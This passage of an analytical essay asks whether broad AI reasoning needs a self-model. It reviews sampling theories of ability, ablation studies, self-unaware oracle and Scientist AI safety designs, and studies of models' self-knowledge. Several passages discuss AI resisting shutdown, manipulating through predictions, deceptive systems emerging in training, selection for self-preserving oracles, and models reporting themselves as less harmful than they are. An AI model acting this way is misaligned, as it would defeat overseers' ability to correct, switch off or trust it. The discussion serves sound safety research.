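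The correlations come from the dice that two tests share. If one test uses 20 dice, another uses 21 and they have 5 in common, the expected correlation is 5/√(20 × 21), or about 0.24.

In later versions of the theory, each test draws at random on a large number of independent elements in the mind. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, all equally important, and each test draws on 40 percent of them:

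1. Each test uses 400 elements.
2. The chance that two tests both use a given element is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they share about 160.
3. The expected correlation is 160/√(400 × 400) = 160/400 = 0.4.

More generally, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂) (Tredoux 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

With ten tests, the chance that all of them use a given element is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so among 1,000 elements probably none is common to all ten. Yet every pair of tests correlates at about 0.4, and the first component of the scores would account for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46 percent, of the variance, which is about what psychologists find in people.

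Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish it from overlapping elements. *Measuring mental capacity*, a modern comparison of the two theories, also calls them "statistically indistinguishable", although they describe the brain in radically different ways.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's elements are just general ability cut into pieces, because the theory assumes that each one can contribute to any problem. The objection has more force for language models than for people. To produce a correlation of 0.75, each test would have to draw on three-quarters of the elements. About 56 of the 1,000 elements would then be in all ten tests, and a typical element would be in seven or eight. One could still call these elements a bundle, but they would hardly be narrow. High correlations between benchmarks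 therefore count against a bundle of separate skills that resemble chess programs, but not against a bundle whose parts are shared across many tests.

### Training one skill and removing another

Two kinds of experiment can distinguish these possibilities better than correlations can. One is to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at others. The other is to change something inside the network and see which abilities get worse.

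In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add six-digit numbers and worked out how it did so. They then copied the addition circuit into a larger network and trained that network on a mixture of 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. The new network was accurate and used the addition circuit for both operations. A circuit learned for one task can therefore help perform another. But addition and subtraction are closely related, and the researchers had inserted the circuit themselves.

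GPT-3 did many tasks without extra training for each one, which suggests much wider transfer. But this range is weak evidence of one mechanism, because GPT-3's training text contained examples of so many tasks. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on geometry, for example, and another on the same amount of unrelated material, then test both on contract law.

Even a clear gain in contract law wouldn't prove a general mechanism. Suppose that in Thomson's model with 40 percent draws, training on geometry improves all 400 elements that geometry uses. Contract law uses about 160 of these, so it improves about 40 percent as much as geometry does, and every other subject improves by a similar amount. Such transfer would refute the idea that a model's skills are wholly separate, but we would expect it equally from overlapping elements or from a general ability.

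Removing parts of the network could settle more. In Thomson's model, where each test draws on 400 of 1,000 elements, removing any 10 elements would take about 4 from each test. If all the tests relied on a single small mechanism, removing it would badly damage performance on every test. An experimenter would need to rule out parts that only read the input, since a model that can't read the question will also fail every test.

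The arithmetic studies come closest to this experiment. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation, so the neurons used for addition and division overlap but are far from identical. According to Naganna and colleagues, earlier work showed that removing the arithmetic neurons severely impairs arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

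That result counts against both a single mechanism that does everything and Thomson's random draws. If arithmetic used a random 40 percent of the elements, removing them all would take away about 40 percent of the elements used by every other skill. Arithmetic seems to be more separate than that, at least in the later layers. Willerman and Bailey (1987) made a similar argument about people in *A note on Thomson's sampling theory for correlations among mental tests*. They thought Thomson's theory was probably wrong because at least some verbal and nonverbal abilities are independent of each other.

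Even if skills such as arithmetic are separate inside a model, their scores may be correlated because developers used more computing power and text to train some models than others. That would explain both the many separate rules inside the models and the strong general factor in their scores. But the experiments that removed neurons mostly left the earlier layers and the attention heads intact, and those parts could contain a mechanism that many tasks share.

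### How much a chess engine should count

Narrow programs that work without a self-model are stronger counterexamples if a broad system is a bundle of separate skills than if it has one general ability, especially if the programs are varied. Suppose that a self-model is one of Thomson's elements and that 40 percent of tasks require it. The chance that none of ten randomly chosen tasks requires it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Ten varied programs that succeeded without self-models would then be strong evidence that no such element exists.

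However, the actual counterexamples are a biased sample. Most come from board games, which can't test whether a self-model helps when the system's own computation or condition affects the result. Narrow programs that did well at forecasting demand on their own power supply, or at managing a machine that wears out as it works, would be much better evidence.

If a broad system instead relies mostly on a shared mechanism, narrow programs are weaker evidence about what general reasoning requires. Deep Blue, for example, played chess without the general abilities that people use for it, so its success couldn't show what those abilities require.

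On present evidence, language models look like bundles of separate skills when they do quick arithmetic, which gives critics of the self-model claim some support. Defenders can fairly reply that most of these experiments used small models and single-step problems, and that Juan and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Tredoux makes the related point against Thomson that complex problems have steps that depend on one another, so something has to divide the work and combine the results. In a long project, that part of the system would have the most use for information about its own progress and limits. Neither the studies of arithmetic neurons nor the performance of a chess engine tests that part.

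## Designs for capable systems that do not know what they are

Some AI safety researchers would like to build a capable system with no self-model, because a system that doesn't know it exists can't plan to stop people switching it off. Such a system may hold many facts about systems like it, but it has no representation that it identifies as itself. Chess engines are already capable systems of this kind. But if general reasoning needs a self-model, no system without one can reason well about everything.

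A designer who accepts the scope reply should expect self-ignorance to have no effect on a system's performance in a closed domain, and to reduce it more as the domain widens. Suppose a self-ignorant system does as well as any other on tasks that its own presence doesn't affect, and half as well on the rest. It loses 0.05 percent of its successes if its presence affects one task in 1,000, and 15 percent if it affects three in ten.

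On the bundle view, a designer can build a broadly capable system from parts that do not know what they are and lose almost no performance. The risk then moves to whatever coordinates the parts, where a self-model would be most useful.

### An oracle with no concept of "me"

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which Byrnes labelled preliminary brainstorming, describes an oracle that does not know what it is. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Byrnes's oracle would learn by predicting hidden pieces of its data, which might be everything on the internet. He pictured it in three ways: as an imaginary computer with unlimited power that searches for the simplest program to fit the data, as a huge descendant of the language model GPT-2, and as an algorithm loosely modelled on the human neocortex.

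The oracle's model of the world would not label any entity as "me". If the oracle ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from news stories that an AI project uses that supercomputer, but it wouldn't conclude that it is that project. Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person point of view.

Such a system can't take a question as a request, because it doesn't know that anyone is talking to it. People would instead write ordinary software that searches its world model. To look for a cure for cancer, the software finds the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. In that scenario, a university scientist might combine immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. Doctors then try the combination.

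Even the least improbable scenario for a cure may be unlikely. Suppose the oracle assigns a 2 percent probability to a cure within ten years and 0.04 percent to its most probable detailed scenario. That scenario then accounts for only 0.04/2, or one in fifty, of the futures that contain a cure. It may still be the best place to start, but the doctors should expect to ask for many more scenarios.

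A second question is trickier because newspapers write about the oracle in Mexico after its first success, and the oracle reads them. If asked about Alzheimer's disease, it may find that the most likely scenario is one in which scientists in Mexico consult their oracle. It would then have to predict its own answer from the outside, which it couldn't do perfectly. Byrnes therefore suggested asking only for a cure found by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

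He claimed such a system would be about as safe as anyone could hope for. Manipulation, deception and self-preservation seemed impossible for a system that didn't know it was a computation in the physical world. The failure he could think of was an incomplete answer. For example, a scenario in which "cancer is cured" might not mention a plague that kills the patients. He thought people could catch such omissions by asking about side effects and rejecting very improbable scenarios.

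He also thought the oracle could compete with other designs. It couldn't use reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from rewards, but it could learn to predict from plenty of data, including about 100,000 years of video on YouTube. The oracle could also help improve itself if its builders asked in the third person how scientists might make this type of system better.

### Would good prediction produce a self-model anyway?

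Rohin Shah, who had summarised Drexler's proposal, disagreed in the post's comments. He wrote that anyone trying to predict the world often does better by knowing that they affect it. He expected a GPT-2 descendant or a neocortex-like algorithm to build a self-model, and pointed out that the neocortex-like algorithm sounded like a description of humans, who have self-models. Shah agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid the dangers of an AI with its own goals. But he said nobody had any idea how to ensure that a system stayed self-unaware, or how to tell in advance whether it would.

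Byrnes withdrew two of his examples of self-unaware systems. The first was any system that deterministically computes an output from an input. Shah replied that an ordinary reinforcement learner can be such a program. The second was the imaginary computer, whose search procedure has no self-model but might select a predictive program that does. The same is true of a language model, whose training procedure is short and well understood but produces a network that is neither.

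Shah's argument is weaker for a system that learns from a fixed archive. Nothing the system does can change a newspaper from 1995, so knowing that it affects the world doesn't help it predict the next word. The argument is much stronger if people publish the system's answers, act on them, and then train it on what happened next.

Another commenter noted that evolution has no self-model and still produces things that preserve themselves. If companies keep funding oracles whose answers happen to make oracles look valuable, and drop the rest, then after several rounds the surviving oracles could favour their own survival without knowing that they exist. Byrnes replied that an oracle would act to preserve itself no more often than chance, since nothing in it connects its answers to their results. That may be true of a single oracle, but it doesn't address the objection, which is about how people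 choose between many oracles.

### Two things a designer could cut off

A system can steer the world through its answers only if it knows what it is doing ("I wrote 0 into this register") and what effect that will have (the programmers read the register and change their plans). Byrnes observed that a designer can prevent this steering by withholding either piece of knowledge.

Withholding the consequences means cleaning the data so that the system never reads about the effects of its own answers. One commenter thought this nearly hopeless. He had worked for an advertising firm that removed personal details from its customer data to the legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people.

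Byrnes preferred to withhold self-knowledge from the system. It could read anything, including news about itself, but the software would keep its model of the world separate from all records of its own processing. He saw this as a computer security problem that engineers might solve, and might even prove they had solved.

Good security would keep any record of the computation out of the world model, but the system could still infer a self-model from public facts. A predictor that reads a detailed description of a particular oracle, including its typical mistakes, might start using that description in its own calculations. Shah and Byrnes disagreed roughly about whether this could happen without any record of the predictor's own processing, and neither had evidence.

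### What Byrnes thought later

Within a month Byrnes had replaced the proposal. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (August 2019), he called the attempt to keep the system ignorant of itself "entirely unnecessary". He now expected safety to come from fixing the training data in advance, stopping all learning before anyone asked the system questions, and asking only about worlds without advanced AI. He had also come to think that self-ignorance could make a system worse at modelling the world, because knowing how it came to believe something seems useful.

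A system that can't tell where its beliefs came from is at a disadvantage even in domains that don't contain it. If a warehouse robot believes that an aisle is clear, it matters whether the belief came from a camera a minute ago or a floor plan from last year. But a system could store a source and a date with each belief without recording whose beliefs they are.

Byrnes soon lost some confidence in this version too. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which he wrote later that August, examined how a predictor that models its own interactions might become manipulative. He afterwards added a note to the earlier post saying he was no longer excited about the direction. By June 2021, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he believed that general AI probably needs reinforcement learning, so a pure predictor could be only part of it. He also called using the term "self-awareness"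 his first and biggest mistake.

He had wanted to distinguish processing in which some steps of the program become more likely because of their expected effects outside the program, which he called "4th-wall-breaking", from processing in which no steps do. If engineers show a predictor its own internal activity from a moment ago and have it predict that activity along with everything else, it has information about its own computation. But it may still just predict this data as it does any other, without trying to influence anything.

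A predictor can produce self-fulfilling prophecies without any self-model. Byrnes imagined a predictor of share prices whose owners secretly read its internal predictions. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Suppose it watches 100 shares, has no real skill, and predicts that 50 will rise and 50 will fall. All 50 predicted rises come true because of the buying, but only about 25 of the predicted falls do. The predictor therefore learns to predict rises everywhere.

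Here, self-ignorance leaves the predictor with a false explanation of why prices rise. Byrnes would fix this by giving it information about what the owners did. A third-person record is enough, as it was for the investment service whose clients moved the market.

Byrnes was only slightly optimistic that training a predictor would not produce the dangerous kind of processing, and he described the main step in his argument as a low-confidence hunch. A commenter replied that a deceptive system might arise because it is the simplest one that fits the training data, even if nothing rewards the deception. Byrnes thought a system without real-world planning would be simpler still, but they didn't settle the question.

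### Withholding people, or withholding goals

Other designs withhold something different. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, judged each proposal by four standards. The two safety standards are whether the training objective is good and whether the trained system pursues it. The other two are whether developers could afford to train the system and whether it would be good enough to compete with less careful designs.

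In his sixth proposal, STEM AI, developers train a system only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modeling anything else. The main thing it lacks is information about people, and it's hard to deceive people without a model of what they believe.

STEM AI could still learn what it is. Computer science is part of science, so a system that knew enough about processors and learning algorithms could work out a good deal about its own situation unless the developers left those subjects out as well. Restricting the system to STEM subjects also rules out much of what Byrnes's oracle was meant to do. The oracle finds a cure by predicting what human researchers might do, whereas STEM AI would have to find one from the biology alone.

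Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a third design, Scientist AI, in 2025. Bengio, who founded the research organisation LawZero, describes the design as non-agentic in *Introducing LawZero*. According to *The Scientist AI*, agency depends on intelligence, goals and affordances (the means a system has to act on the world). The design limits goals and affordances while making the system as intelligent as possible.

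One part of the system generates ideas and a neutral estimator judges how likely they are to be true. Two features of the training are meant to keep the estimates honest:

- Contextualisation separates facts from claims about them. If a web page states that a certain herb cures cancer, the training data records that somebody wrote this. The system can then learn that people make such claims without learning that they are true.
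- Consequence invariance means that training gives the system no feedback about what its answers cause. Suppose a published forecast that a bank will fail frightens customers into withdrawing their money, and the bank fails. If trainers scored the forecast against that outcome, they would be rewarding the system for frightening people.

In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explained that the system would express hidden causes in natural language so people could ask about them. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each explanation given all the evidence.

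The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it withholds | What it may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Self-unaware oracle | Any link between its world model and itself | Knowledge of people, AI and oracles like it |
| STEM AI | People, and most subjects outside science | Scientific facts that apply to its own hardware |
| Scientist AI | Goals, and feedback about the effects of its answers | Knowledge of agents, and possibly of itself |

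Only the oracle tests the claim about self-models. A working Scientist AI would show that excellent prediction doesn't need goals, but it could still have an accurate self-model. STEM AI would be a much broader counterexample than a chess engine, though a defender could reply that it never reasons about the open world.

Even the oracle doesn't properly test whether general reasoning requires a self-model if its owners follow Byrnes's advice to ask it only about worlds in which no such oracle exists. Those questions leave out the cases in which a self-model is necessary on the open-world reading, so an oracle that answered them well would be like AIXI, reasoning very broadly about a world that doesn't contain it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly recommends phrasing requests to a language model so that it predicts humans and not a malign AI. This is sensible for safety, but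 it makes the evidence about self-models worse.

In 2026 LawZero set out a formal safety argument for Scientist AI, concluding that a predictor trained this way should be "disinterested". The argument includes a proof that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose supervised use would carry more than a chosen amount of risk. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and the proof assumes that such predictors are rare among those that training could start from. Byrnes's commenter, who thought deceptive systems might be the simplest ones, would presumably reject that assumption. The proof also covers only dangers that arise within the predictor, so it does not rule out harm if somebody builds the predictor into an agent.

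Bengio now wants to turn the honest predictor into a capable agent himself. In an interview recorded in April 2026 with Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that it can keep its safety guarantees as an agent. Critics doubt that the guarantees would be as reliable in practice, and worry that the agent will come too late to matter. Such an agent would have more use for a self-model than a pure predictor would.

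### What today's models know about themselves

Chatbots routinely say that they are AI models. This self-description would support Shah's view if language models had acquired it because it helps them reason, but the evidence suggests a more mundane origin.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) followed a family of open models, OLMo, through training. It measured how likely a model was to complete sentences such as "As an AI language model, I don't have …" in the way familiar from AI assistants. After four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, the probability was still near zero, even though the text contained the phrase. The models were then fine-tuned on example conversations in which the assistant itself used such phrases. This raised the probability about 200-fold with 0.65 billion tokens, about 0.016% of the amount of general text.

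Before fine-tuning, the model could already play a chatbot that denies having feelings if a story called for one, and 74 percent of its first-person statements about being an AI came in such stories. It had third-person knowledge of chatbots but didn't apply it to itself. The paper describes fine-tuning as adding something like a policy, a habit of speaking, and expresses doubt that the model has come to believe what it says.

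These results show that a chatbot's statements about itself are poor evidence that general reasoning produced a self-model. They don't prove that the earlier model lacked one, because a model could represent itself internally without ever saying "I am an AI".

Those statements are not very specific either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models predict their own behaviour, they mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general. Showing a model a record of its past behaviour improves its predictions, but a different model given the same record predicts the first model's behaviour at least as well. The models are also biased in their own favour, reporting less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic agent.

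Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour, but it can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model accepts a risky bet 70 percent of the time, and its developers train it to predict "70 percent". If the training changes the model a little, so that it now accepts 60 percent of the time, the prediction is accurate only for the model as it was before training. The developers can measure the new rate and retrain, but doing so may change the behaviour again.

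A model's self-identification can also depend on a label. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models associate their own name with "me" and with good qualities. When accessed through an API, models often did not recognise their own names, and the preference disappeared too. When the researchers told a model that it was a rival, the preference moved to the rival. This suggests that the models did not have much of a self-model, though they could still do many tasks.

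*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with assistant training recognise their own output and react to it. In one test, the researchers told a model that there was a 50 percent chance that they had written the start of its reply. The model answered the question, looked for a change of style, and said whether it thought they had written it. Recognising one's own writing is more like self-identification than reciting "I am an AI" is, but a model could also do it by detecting words that it would have been unlikely to produce.

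These studies count against the claim that a system must model its own tendencies accurately to be broadly capable, because current models are broadly capable but describe themselves badly. The studies provide much less evidence about whether a model tracks its own progress during a long task.

### A model that has never heard of computers

One way to limit a model's self-knowledge is to train it only on text from before computers existed. In 2025, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* called it an open question whether such models could reason as well as modern ones, but measurements now exist.

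In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but removing questions that would make no sense to somebody in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

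Programming was much harder for the old-text models. Levine and colleagues gave them a few example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small edits to the examples. In the most interesting case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward by five, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

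Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with several other models. The two ARC tests here are multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and are unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. Guessing would score about 25 percent on all three tests.

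| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie outperforms GPT-2 XL, the largest version of the model whose descendants Byrnes had in mind, but it has eight times as many parameters. It is far behind Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third as many parameters as talkie, and even further behind the best current models. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, which should suit talkie. Talkie ranked first in every category when models were scored only on the probabilities they assigned to answers. But when models had to write answers, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6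 on the knowledge questions, compared with 94.4 for the modern model Kimi K3.

None of these gaps should be attributed to Talkie's ignorance of what it is, because its training text differs in other ways. The text lacks antibiotics, most of modern physics and every textbook since 1930, as well as computers and AI. It also comes from scanned pages and is full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computation, ordinary machine transcriptions gave 30 percent of the performance of human ones, and about 70 percent after simple cleaning. The modern twin may also know little more about what it is than Talkie does, since it has had no assistant training, and the OLMo models rarely described themselves as AI before they had such training.

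Some later text also slipped into talkie's training data, so the model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. To make it conversational, its developers used one modern Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They didn't report what talkie takes itself to be.

A fairer comparison would keep the modern text and remove only the discussion of AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with a list of blocked terms, for models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of selected material. The filtered models misbehaved less than the unfiltered ones, though adding examples of well-behaved AI worked better than filtering alone. The paper was about behaviour, but a developer could compare the filtered and unfiltered models to test the effect of self-ignorance on ability. If both did equally well on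 subjects unrelated to AI, then training on text about AI contributed nothing to the unfiltered model's ability in those subjects.

### Proteins, chips and AI research

Not knowing what it is should hurt a system more when the system is a larger part of the domain it reasons about. Three kinds of scientific work show how much this effect can vary.

A protein folds the same way whether or not a computer is predicting its shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and related sequences and predicts its structure, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. These estimates give some information about the program's own accuracy, but they don't require it to identify itself. Its developers created a small feedback loop by training it partly on its own predicted structures. They could handle this by labelling those structures as predictions, without the program having to identify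 them as its own.

The physics of a chip doesn't depend on the program that designs it, but the finished chip may run the next version of that program. If the program will account for 2 percent of the chip's work, ignoring this during design would make very little difference. At 40 percent it would matter a great deal, because the chip should suit the program's pattern of calculations. Engineers can measure that pattern and supply it along with those of the other programs the chip will run. The design program could then produce an excellent chip for itself without knowing that it had done so.

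A system that does AI research is much more a part of what it studies. It studies systems like itself, its experiments compete with its own thinking for processors, and what it writes may become training data for its successor. Its own reactions are also a tempting source of evidence. To find out whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, it could imagine how it would respond, but this only makes sense if it knows that it is one of those models.

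Even in AI research, a system may currently gain little from knowing what it is. According to *Strangers to Themselves*, a model's view of itself adds nothing that another model can't get from the same records, so a system doing AI research would do better to run the experiment than to consult itself. It would still need to know how its own suggestions had changed the results. If it proposes 30 training methods and later reads that most laboratories use them, it shouldn't take this as independent confirmation, so it needs a record of where the methods came from.

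Developers also have the most reason to keep a system ignorant of what it is when it does AI research, since it could shape its successor to suit itself. STEM AI's developers would probably have to exclude AI research altogether. Byrnes's method of asking in the third person would allow such research, but it relies on the system not recognising a very detailed description of itself.

### Measuring the need for a self-model

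A developer who widens a system's domain step by step could check at each step whether a self-model has appeared. Asking the system what it is won't do, since assistant training supplies the answer. It would be better to see whether a fact about the system changes what the system does:

1. Choose a weakness that the system doesn't have, such as misreading tables with merged cells. Add a report to its reading material that model K, its real name, has this weakness.
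2. Give it a task with such tables and count how often it checks its work.
3. Repeat this with a fresh copy and a report about model J. Extra checking only after the report about K suggests that the system applies facts about K to itself.
4. Tell another copy that it is J, and see whether the effect follows the label.

If the effect follows the label, the system identifies itself by whatever the prompt says, as in the experiments on self-preference. If it stays with K, the system has a more stable way of identifying itself. The developer should run the test before and after assistant training, using names that don't appear in the training data.

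To find out whether performance depends on the self-model, the developer has to take it away. One way is to train a copy without the relevant text, and another is to suppress the internal activity that carries the information. Either could do other damage, so there has to be a control copy that loses an equal amount of unrelated material. The results might look like this (all the scores are invented):

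| Tasks | Full system | Self-information removed | Unrelated material removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's presence has no effect | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Its presence matters, and it gets records of its effects | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Its presence matters, and it gets no records | 70% | 45% | 68% |

The extra loss from removing self-information is 0 points in the first row, 1 in the second and 23 in the third. Given these results, the developer could keep the system self-ignorant by supplying records, as long as somebody knew which records to keep. If the extra loss in the second row were also around 20 points, records would not be an adequate substitute, and the case that such tasks need a self-model would be much stronger.

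For a system made of several parts, the developer would repeat the removal on one part at a time. On the bundle view, nearly all the extra loss should come from the coordinator. A similar loss from removing the self-information in the translation or chemistry services would be surprising, and would suggest that those services are harder to make self-ignorant than hoped.

The developer should also widen the domain in two ways. One is to add subjects such as Greek poetry and organic chemistry, which make the system broader without making its presence matter more. The other is to add forecasts of its own electricity use, which make its presence matter but add little breadth. Most real products grow in both ways at once, so a developer who tracked only overall performance could easily blame breadth for a loss caused by the electricity forecasts.
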